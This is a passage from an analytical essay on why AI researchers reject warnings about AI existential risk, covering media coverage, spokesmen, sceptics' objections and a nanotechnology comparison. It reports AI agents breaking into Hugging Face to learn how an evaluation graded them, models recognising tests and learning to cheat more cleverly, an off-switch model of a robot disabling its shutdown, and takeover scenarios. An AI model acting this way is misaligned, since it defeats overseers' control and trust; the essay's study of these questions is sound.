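But people can refer to fiction without confusing it with the argument. One of Galanos's interviewees alluded to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* while explaining why it can be better to wait for faster computers. Drezner points out that people who warn about AI also refer to fiction, and that Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" mentioned *Jurassic Park*. He thinks experts and the public both turn to fiction because there are so few historical examples of a technology ending the world. LeCun had signed the 2015 open letter, so he had probably encountered more than the newspaper version of the argument.

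Vael Gates's interviews are the best test of this explanation. Gates's version of the argument didn't involve robots or malice, yet only about half of the newcomers accepted it. For many sceptics, then, it can't be enough to clear up the confusion between the argument and film plots.

More plausibly, the news leaves researchers without any argument at all. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares how often news stories used language of warning or danger before and after the chatbot's release. Such language became more common, and the increase was faster for language that doesn't have to specify what is at risk than for language that does. The analysts also noticed more references to "AI risks" with no explanation. A researcher who relied on these stories would learn that some people are frightened without learning why.

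### Judging the argument by its spokesmen

If researchers judge the argument for AI risk by who makes it, they should find it more convincing from a respected colleague than from a celebrity. In 2014 and 2015, most of its best-known advocates were celebrities. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how prestigious figures from other fields came to present AI as an existential threat, and calls their knowledge of AI questionable. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

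Researchers and journalists at the time contrasted public figures' fears about AI with the views of people in the field. The Popular Science writer who defended the 2015 letter called Musk and Hawking the "collective voice of AI panic". Selman told him that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood the problems of complexity and scaling a little better than newcomers did. Another article in the magazine was headlined *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*.

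Some people judge a claim by who makes it. When BCS, the British professional body for computing, asked for views on a prediction by Elon Musk, several respondents answered with insults, including "loony" and "pothead". Another dismissed everything Musk says as hyperbole. However, these respondents were not necessarily AI researchers, and the prediction seems to have been about jobs rather than extinction.

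Russell's reception is harder to explain this way. He co-wrote the leading textbook on AI and began to speak publicly about the risk in 2013. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of 12 years of arguing about AI risk, Krueger recalls that colleagues dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "philosophy" and wrote off Russell as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") researcher, meaning one who used approaches older than machine learning. Perhaps they trusted only people who worked on deep learning, which was then taking over the field, or perhaps they would have found a reason to discount anyone.

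In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had earlier played down the risk, left Google so that he could warn about AI more freely. Nobody could dismiss him for lacking credentials. If researchers had only been waiting for someone with his standing to make the argument, worry in the AI Impacts survey should have risen between 2022 and 2023, but it fell. However, news coverage also became more alarming after ChatGPT, which could have offset Hinton's influence, so the comparison is inconclusive.

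The suspicion that worried people know less about machine learning may also contain a little truth. In Field's survey, safety researchers were slightly less familiar than others with standard machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. But the survey included only a handful of safety researchers, and not knowing that term doesn't make someone wrong about oversight.

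Judging an argument partly by who makes it is often reasonable, since nobody has time to check everything. People who take the risk seriously also do this. For example, *Book Review* (2020), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, half-jokingly recommends Russell's book because he is a distinguished scientist.

### Defending the field

Researchers might also reject the warnings because they hear them as accusations. If so, they would probably object more strongly to a claim that blames AI research than to an equally frightening one that doesn't.

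Russell favours this explanation, which he calls "tribalism". His main evidence is the AI100 report, which said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell found this astonishing from a field whose long-term goal is human-level or superhuman intelligence. He compared it to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Since the report gave no evidence for the claim, he concluded that its contributors were defending their field against a perceived attack.

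This guess about motive depends on a generous reading of one sentence, in which the report denied the prospect of a "race of superhuman robots". Someone could agree with that sentence and still expect superhuman software.

Russell's better evidence is how some people in AI reply to warnings. Etzioni compared people who give such warnings to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Both men treated a warning about one danger as opposition to the whole technology. Russell replies that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

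Krueger remembers less heated reactions. After about 2016, when he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and politely changing the subject. People who feel accused usually argue back, so these researchers seem to have been indifferent, or embarrassed for him, more than defensive.

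Researchers have practical reasons to resent frightening coverage. Many of the specialists Galanos interviewed thought hype could harm their work, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted to making slightly exaggerated promises to get funding. But a researcher can resent a headline without rejecting the argument behind it. Selman hated the coverage of the 2015 letter and still thought that "a few people" should work on defining the problem of superintelligence.

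Coverage can also discourage worried researchers from speaking publicly. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) retells a story from Russell's book. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminators. A less committed researcher might have stopped talking to the public after that, and their colleagues would then have heard fewer careful versions of the argument.

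### Too many false alarms

If repeated false alarms reduce trust, senior researchers should be more sceptical than junior ones, because they have lived through more of them. In the AI Impacts data, senior respondents were about as worried as junior ones.

Some technical people do cite failed predictions as a reason to doubt new ones. One of the BCS respondents wrote that every new technology brings predictions like Musk's and that they "have always proven wrong". According to an article reposted by The Living Library, Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a critic of the AI industry, has said there is no more evidence of existential risk from AI now than there was in 1950.

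Most warnings of extinction have had no deadline, so they could not be proved wrong by a date passing. Promises about what AI would soon be able to do, however, have repeatedly failed. One of Galanos's interviewees, who used neural networks to study Parkinson's disease, described at least three peaks of excitement about them. He said the name makes people think of brains, so they expect something as intelligent as an animal and then lose interest. A researcher who remembers these disappointments may distrust any dramatic claim about AI, including a claim that it will be powerful enough to be dangerous. The press is partly to blame for this distrust, but its hopeful stories may have contributed as much as its frightening ones.

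### Experiments on other audiences

Some experiments have tested how the public responds to alarming messages about technology, though it is unclear how far their results apply to experts. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes one such experiment, on cobots, robots that work alongside people in factories. Participants read newspaper articles that presented cobots positively or negatively. They rated the positive articles more favourably, especially in their emotional reactions, but the effect was weak.

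These ratings show that readers noticed the tone of an article, but not whether exaggeration makes people distrust the scientists behind a story. A researcher who builds cobots could also compare the article with what she already knows, which most participants could not do. Studies of frightening health campaigns or false storm warnings have the same problem, because the audience usually has to take the expert's word.

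The Harvard survey is more relevant. Its respondents attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

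So an extremely alarming title did not put newcomers off, at least those curious enough to attend. The drop among experts is consistent with a backlash, but they may have heard a good objection from the other side. Only 89 people completed both surveys, so the 20% could be a handful of people. Unlike a headline, the event also gave the audience arguments and time for questions.

### Nanotechnology and grey goo

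The field of nanotechnology pushed out a set of ideas after frightening publicity. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for tiny machines that would build products with atomic precision. He also described a worst case in which, as University of Toronto Magazine retells it, self-copying machines powered by the sun and feeding on natural chemicals would devour every living thing and leave a "grey goo". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) adapted the idea into a story about swarms of tiny robots that attack people.

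Drexler set out a technical version in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT dissertation. He proposed machinery that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants, much as enzymes do in a cell. Popular accounts turned this into robots with tiny fingers that pick up single atoms. Chemists had good reason to call that impossible, because atoms that bond strongly cannot simply be picked up and put down. In notes on a conversation with Drexler, Open Philanthropy (2015) warns against confusing his two books, since people sometimes take a criticism of one as a criticism of the other. This is clearer evidence of people mistaking the popular version for the technical one than anyone has produced for AI.

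The defensive reaction is also easier to see. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of inventing a monster that had "scared our children". A writer in *The New Atlantis* thought the two had talked past each other, and that Drexler's ideas should be dismissed only if someone showed them to be scientifically unsound, not because they caused fear.

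Funding was also at stake, because the American government was increasing its support for nanotechnology. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that scientists in loosely related fields wanted to distance themselves from grey goo and falsely denied his original ideas in the process. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he adds that researchers "hijacked" the word to fund work on new materials. He also says that a National Research Council committee reviewed his analysis in 2006 and made favourable recommendations, which went against the politics of federal science funding. Drexler is not a neutral source on his own defeat, and scholars disagree about what caused it.

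Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, put much of the blame for the polarised debate on science magazines. They argue that editors recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy. If they are right, the polarising coverage came from publications that scientists read and trusted. *The Drexler-Smalley Debate* instead traces the dispute to real differences over goals, methods and theories, and over what an assembler, Drexler's molecule-building machine, was supposed to be. Those differences would have existed even without publicity about grey goo.

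Granqvist and Laurila look beyond the two men to communities in American nanotechnology that competed for position and decided who belonged in the field. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, doubts that nanotechnology was a new scientific field and stresses its role in science policy. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) argues that speculative claims first gave the field legitimacy, but that the field later rejected them as people redefined the word "nanotechnology" to be closer to what laboratories could deliver.

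The ideas may also have been too hard to put into practice. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* asks why the military did not fund them if hostility from mainstream scientists was the only obstacle. The military would presumably have worried less than chemists did about the ideas frightening children. Drexler says that protein design, the first step on his path, proved "remarkably difficult" until deep learning transformed it.

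The timing also counts against grey goo as the main cause. At a conference in 1999, a reporter for MIT Technology Review found enthusiasts and serious researchers largely oblivious to each other's ideas. That was a year before Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and also before *Prey* and the exchange with Smalley. The panic probably hardened a division that already existed.

AI safety research has so far become more accepted at leading AI conferences, whereas Drexler's ideas fell out of mainstream nanotechnology. Russell, a respected AI researcher, also supported safety work from early on. The nanotechnology case shows that frightening publicity can contribute to the rejection of technical work, but not that it usually does.

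Nanotechnology has also affected how some people see the case for AI risk. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI invents tiny solar-powered replicators and uses them to kill everyone. In *For FAI*, a discussion of whether such scenarios help the cause, one participant says the leap from a smart computer to nanobots would have made them dismiss the whole idea almost immediately if they had not already read a lot of Yudkowsky's work and trusted him. The off-putting detail came from an advocate, so better journalism would not have removed it.

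Drexler has said that if he could start again, he would still describe the risks. But he would choose a less catchy name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and he would describe desktop factories instead of anything resembling a swarm.

### What publicity brought to AI safety

Dramatic publicity also has benefits. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist and potentially misleading, but argues that the public needs "evocative stories" to engage with a technical debate. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark used such a story in 2014, when they tied an article to the release of the AI film *Transcendence* and warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

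*Superintelligence* came out a few months later, with a quotation from Bill Gates on the back cover. Krueger says the AI community widely criticised the book, but he credits it with starting the conversation. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The Popular Science writer complained that the donation had given journalists another alarming quotation from someone who isn't an AI researcher. Musk's comments were easy for sceptics to criticise, but his money paid for research that could answer them.

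Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that by 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference had given the subject some legitimacy. Fewer colleagues mocked him openly, but he still found most of them uninterested, so they had come to tolerate the research more than they agreed with its premises.

The exaggerated newspaper coverage of the 2015 letter had little to do with Musk's grant. He announced it only four days after the letter appeared, and he had already compared AI to "summoning the demon" the previous October. Attention from wealthy and famous people probably did more for the field than sensational headlines did, but it is difficult to get one without the other because journalists like to quote these people's warnings.

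These benefits also make the harm harder to measure. A study of press coverage that interviewed only sceptics would find researchers the coverage had put off but miss anyone who read an exaggerated story in 2015, looked up the real argument and joined the field.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A single experiment could test all four explanations by recruiting AI researchers who do not work on safety and randomly varying four features of what they read. Each feature would have two versions, each shown to half of the researchers, and the experiment would include all 16 combinations.

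| What researchers would read | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| A sensational or a sober news report of the same event | After the sensational report, more researchers pick the film version when asked what the argument is. They also agree less with the argument, but the gap closes once everyone has read the technical version |
| A passage from the 2014 article, presented as the work of Hawking or of Russell | Researchers agree less when they see Hawking's name |
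| An introduction that calls AI researchers reckless or one that credits them with finding the problem | Researchers agree less when the introduction blames them |
| A reminder of failed predictions about AI or a neutral text of the same length | Researchers agree less after the reminder |

The experimenter could avoid deception by using an article that Hawking and Russell wrote together and truthfully naming either of them. Participants would read the news report, take the quiz, then read the technical argument and rate their agreement with it. Asking for their agreement before the technical argument as well would show whether an explanation reverses any drop in agreement caused by the news report.

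Every participant would count in all four comparisons, which keeps the sample manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. For a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that is about 390 in each half, or 780 altogether. On Field's five-point question about whether catastrophic risks are overstated, it would correspond to a difference of roughly 0.24 points. AI Impacts analysed about twice as many responses in 2024, so the study is feasible, though testing how the features interact would require more people.

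Participants can't experience years of headlines in one sitting, and reminding them of failed predictions is a weak substitute for living through them. A longer study could pay participants to read popular news stories for six months, with a random half reading each week's most popular stories about AI danger and the other half reading equally popular stories about something else. If the first half were then less willing than the second to read a technical paper on AI danger, that would be much better evidence than recollections of what colleagues said at conferences.

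## What objections do well-informed sceptics raise?

Sceptics who have studied the technical case for AI risk and rejected it are easy to find, and headlines can't explain their views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and returns to that review in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He took the book's details seriously and still found its argument flawed. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence in its first footnote as an example of the outlook they oppose. Yann LeCun has set out the argument that a machine would resist shutdown and explained why he rejects it.

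Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who takes the risk very seriously, collected 35 objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and sorted them into six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, with 13 entries, including the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people can always turn a machine off. Under "bias" he includes his suspicion, for which he offers no data, that sensational coverage has given many researchers a "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk makes them think of Hollywood.

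He also borrows the word "denial" from arguments about the climate, and defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". At first he applies "denialism" only to people who deny the risks of existing systems. He allows "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. But he soon drops the distinction. He recommends education to counter denialism, and writes that a sharp mind will find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

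The word "denialism" is hard to defend when applied to doubts about superintelligence. Climate scientists can point to long temperature records, whereas the consensus Yampolskiy describes is mainly among AI safety researchers, and few people enter that field unless they already think the risk is real. About half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10%. Yampolskiy replies that expertise in building AI is not expertise in AI safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. That is a fair point, but it becomes circular if only people already convinced of the risk count as experts. Several capable people have studied the literature and remained unconvinced.

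### Human-level AI is far off

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that dangerous AI is a long way off and that a problem that distant isn't worth anyone's effort yet.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell mostly attacks the second claim. If astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years to act. The right time to start depends on both how long the solution will take and when the danger will arrive. If superintelligence is forty years away, people can safely wait thirty years to start on the alignment problem if it needs ten years of work, but they are already late if it needs fifty. Russell also thought Ng's comparison with Mars was the wrong one. In Russell's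 version, humanity is preparing to move to Mars and nobody has considered what people will breathe when they arrive.

Sceptics use Russell's example of an asteroid to argue the opposite. Four AI researchers, writing in Noema, point out that people spend little on deflecting meteors because a strike is improbable and other problems, such as the move to clean energy, are more pressing. In Russell's version, astronomers have already seen the asteroid. His analogy therefore persuades only someone who already thinks AI is on course for superintelligence, and that claim needs its own argument.

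Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 doubted that AI systems able to do all human jobs would be built soon, or at all. About a fifth said that humanity would never build them. Of the 73 who said it eventually would, only 32% expected this within fifty years, and 40% expected it in fifty to two hundred years.

LeCun now bases his objection on the limits of current methods. In a Paris lecture on 16 September, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that large language models are very limited and "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence. These models essentially learn to predict the next word in a sequence. LeCun prefers the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings to anticipate how the physical world will change.

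This disagreement is more about how to build advanced AI than about whether it can be built. LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, and presents his architecture as a better way to build AI that understands the world. If he succeeds, someone will have to work out how to make his machines pursue what their designers intend, regardless of the limits of language models.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, also rejects the idea of superintelligence, which he calls a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He attributes to Geoffrey Hinton the argument that scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, then make as many copies as they like and pool what the copies learn, leading to exponential growth. Jordan says that none of these steps is credible. The claim that scientists understand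 the brain is certainly open to doubt, but the claim about copying isn't, because companies already run many copies of the same model at once. The technical case for AI risk also doesn't depend on whether a machine works like a brain.

Marcus concedes more than either of them, because he thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, though they aren't yet. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus said he disagreed with him "around timing" but found Coxon's account of how people inside two leading companies think plausible.

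Recent progress has weakened the objection, as LeCun's own remarks show. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that present AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions are a problem for the objection because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which introduces three lectures by Paul Christiano, summarises his view that AI will soon start to automate AI research as it already has mathematics, and that capabilities will then improve much faster within a year or two.

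He may be wrong about that. In an August 2026 essay, which they list in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. A well-informed person can still believe that skill at code and proofs won't carry over to choosing good research questions, and that human-level AI is therefore decades away. But this doubt is much narrower than Ng's, and it could disappear within a few years.

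### AI systems have no drives of their own

A long Facebook statement by LeCun, which Yampolskiy quotes, shows that he understands the technical argument for AI risk, although his short remark about jealousy and self-preservation sounds like a reply to a science fiction film. LeCun wrote that people want resources and influence because evolution built those drives into them for survival, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines. He then described the claim that the drives will emerge anyway as sub-goals, so that a robot told to get coffee destroys everything in its path and perhaps works out how to prevent people from turning it off. He answered that engineers would have to be "extremely talented" and also "extremely stupid and careless" to build that robot, because they would have left obvious safeguards out of its objective.

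LeCun therefore allows that somebody could build a machine that resists shutdown. He denies that anybody competent would.

Russell answered him in a public exchange in 2019 with a toy model of the off-switch argument. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, there is a small chance that a person will switch it off, and the robot can stop that person.

A few invented numbers show when stopping the person pays. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything, and that there is a 1% chance of somebody switching it off on the way. If it simply sets out, its expected score is 0.99. If it first disables its off switch, at a cost of 0.002 in lost time, it gets 0.998. In general it disables the switch whenever

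*c* < *pV*,

where *c* is the cost of doing so, *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *V* is the value of the task. At a cost of 0.02 the robot would leave the switch alone. The argument doesn't imply that every machine will resist shutdown, only that a machine with this kind of objective will do so when resistance is cheap enough.

With LeCun's safeguard, the engineers subtract 0.1 from the score if the robot touches the switch. Disabling it then yields 0.898, so the robot sets out with the switch intact. LeCun is right that this is easy. But if the robot can lock the kitchen door behind it for a penalty of 0.003, it will do that instead and score 0.997. The engineers can penalise locking the door as well, and then the next workaround. The real disagreement is about whether they can write a safeguard that covers every route to the same result, including routes the machine finds and they don't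 foresee, which was also the problem with the cleaning robot.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold a different version of the view that AI is a tool. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", which is partly a recommendation. Yampolskiy objects that the line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy and will shift as tools become more capable. This is a reasonable objection to people who think a tool simply can't have goals, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write at length about how companies should control agents.

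In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That may be true of the score they were pursuing, but OpenAI presumably did not want them to attack another company. The technical case for concern starts from this gap between the goal a system pursues and what its developers want, so LeCun's description supports the argument he means to dismiss.

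The episode is much weaker evidence of a drive to survive or gain power. According to Christiano and Wiblin, it followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those differences are large, but it is now difficult to maintain that an AI system will use harmful means only if engineers build in a desire for them. It remains unclear whether future systems will go as far as instrumental convergence predicts, and LeCun can still argue that better engineers would have stopped these agents.

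### Engineers will find and fix the faults

In Gates's interviews, researchers most often rejected the alignment argument because they trusted ordinary engineering, though this label covered a mix of answers. Researchers said that developers or testers would deal with such problems, that nobody would write an objective with such dangerous consequences, or that AI doesn't need perfect alignment to be safe.

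Some sceptics observed that people have alignment problems too. Employees and politicians don't do exactly what others want, and society copes, so perhaps it would cope with imperfect machines. This is a better point than it may seem, because it raises the question of how much misalignment is tolerable. But society copes partly because people can check one another and nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, so we can infer little from the comparison about a system that is.

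Yampolskiy quotes a critic named Kruel, who makes a version of the engineering argument based on competition. Kruel argues that an AI is a product, not a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Each generation must be better than its rivals at understanding what people mean and doing it, or it won't survive development and the market. On this view, the first superhuman system will be the latest in a long line of systems that people chose because they behaved as people wanted.

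Yampolskiy replies that better doesn't mean good, and that most software is evidence of how badly the process works. This reply is inadequate, because civilisation has survived a great deal of bad software, which developers release and then repair when it fails. To rebut Kruel's argument, a safety advocate has to show that an AI system could hide a fault until it was powerful, or that its first serious failure would leave nobody able to repair it.

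The evidence on hidden faults has come to favour those who are worried about them. Buyers and testers select for behaviour they can see, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models now regularly recognise tests. Christiano adds that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, and he describes the available fixes as "promising but partial". If he is right, some repairs will remove the warning signs without removing the fault.

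Narayanan and Kapoor read the incidents of 2026 more hopefully in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would become visible before it did serious damage. They think the incidents support this prediction because the agents were bad at hiding their traces, the public learned of their behaviour while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. This is evidence for their view, but it can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

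Sceptics also argue that the failures were avoidable. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable", that the agents' sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

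Two defenders of the engineering argument describe leading developers as incompetent. They may well be right, but this weakens their argument, which relied on developers doing competent work. Knowing that accidents can be prevented is reassuring only if somebody is going to prevent them. LeCun also said in Seoul that AI would be safer to build than jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. Aircraft became safe under regulators who could ground a plane, and after investigators had learned from many crashes.

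Narayanan and Kapoor accept the difficulty, and write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and evaluating a system. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which restricts it from outside. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling stronger agents will require better methods, which companies will have to invest in. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

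The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, disputes that control without alignment is enough. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* sets out to rebut this and five other claims from the original essay. The worry is that a system may become better than its keepers at finding gaps in the restrictions on it. But both sides now agree that somebody has to do a lot of deliberate work. The informed sceptic's claim that ordinary engineering will deal with the problem now depends on companies starting to practise it.

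### Intelligence is not the same as power

A very intelligent system with the wrong goal would still need a way to act on the world, and many sceptics think the case for extinction fails at this step.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity, which changed almost everything over several decades. They argue that progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption each happen on their own timescale. A laboratory might produce an impressive system in a year, but hospitals and power companies would take much longer to rely on it. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says there are "so many bottlenecks" between capability and impact that the large effects will take decades. He also says the existential threat is a valid worry and that he is glad people are researching it. He is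 at most a borderline sceptic by the definition used here.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker disputes the idea of superintelligence itself. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes him objecting to the treatment of intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to omniscient machines. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans.

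Alexander's reply addresses the first half of Pinker's argument but not the second. Machines can become much more capable than people even if no one has defined intelligence precisely. But they would still have to run experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. How far a superior mind could reduce the number of experiments it needs is an open question that neither man can settle by argument.

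Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then in 2030 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities. A chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

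Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a virus would be so easy to make. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, he says, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. He adds that plans for chemical weapons are freely available online, but that laws and police keep people from getting the materials.

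Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in the same report. Nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

Both sides can cite Stuxnet, because the worm did get in. The facility was not connected to the internet, so the attackers needed a person to carry the worm inside, and some safety researchers expect an AI to get past physical barriers by finding such a person. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick one of them into making a virus. Xing would presumably reply that all the difficulties he has described would still apply to that scientist.

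The article in Noema has perhaps the best version of this objection, because it applies to almost any scenario. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would understand this and would want humanity to survive, just as people want the plants that produce their oxygen to survive. It could do without people only after machines had taken over everything from mining to chip-making, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step. Robotics also advances more slowly than software. CNN notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for bringing his Optimus robot to consumers.

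*AI 2027* partly accepts the objection that physical obstacles would slow an AI down. Its AI doesn't kill anybody until it has its own factories, and in the meantime it cures most diseases and appears to be safe. The scenario therefore depends on whether people would use their chances to stop it. If the machines were profitable and seemed friendly at every step, people would have no obvious moment to refuse the next one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the same danger, saying that people might "silently cross the point of no return". How useful the delay is also depends on whether engineers can find a hidden fault.

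There is some useful arithmetic here. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios involve a long chain of contingencies, and that a failure at any link would prevent the disaster. If a scenario has six links and each has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before, the whole has a chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. With 80% at each link it is 26%, so the conclusion depends heavily on modest differences of opinion about each step. And a disaster needs only one scenario to succeed. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give

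1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

But the routes aren't independent, because an AI that can't maintain its own computers without human help has that problem on every one of them. The objection that AI depends on people is therefore stronger than any objection about viruses or missiles.

Marcus writes that even if a superintelligence had a hostile motive, somebody would still have to explain how that would lead to the complete annihilation of humanity. He says he has never seen anyone who warns of annihilation explain this "with nuance and sophistication", and he thinks such people know nothing about how wars work. His complaint is fair against anyone who predicts that everyone will die, as Soares does, but it is less damaging to the broader claim of existential risk. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems making the decisions while people are powerless to stop them, and he says it would be terrible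 even if nobody died. Such a takeover would count as an existential catastrophe without requiring a perfect virus, though the machines would still have to gain and keep control of physical things.

The evidence from 2026 does not refute most of this objection. OpenAI's agents defeated digital barriers but did not test physical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think cyberattack is a special case because agents can carry it out on their own. They admit, however, that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it because they gave too little weight to how unevenly AI abilities advance. Slow adoption also offers less protection than they first supposed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and nobody had adopted them yet.

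A sceptic may accept that physical harm is possible but think that people will cause it first. Lazar and colleagues argue that any harm a rogue AI could do is far more likely to come earlier, from a "rogue human" with an AI's help. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees were likewise more worried about misuse. This seems right for weapons, and controls on dangerous materials would hinder both the human and the machine. But the argument doesn't extend to the gradual loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

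### Nobody can test the claim

Khlaaf's most general objection is about method. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN. In the same report, Soares treated the details as beside the point, because a self-improving AI would find strategies that people can't imagine. His claim is clearly open to her objection, since no failure to find a workable strategy could count against it. Xing calls such appeals "handwaving" and says they are fine in conversation or a debate, but legislators need a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

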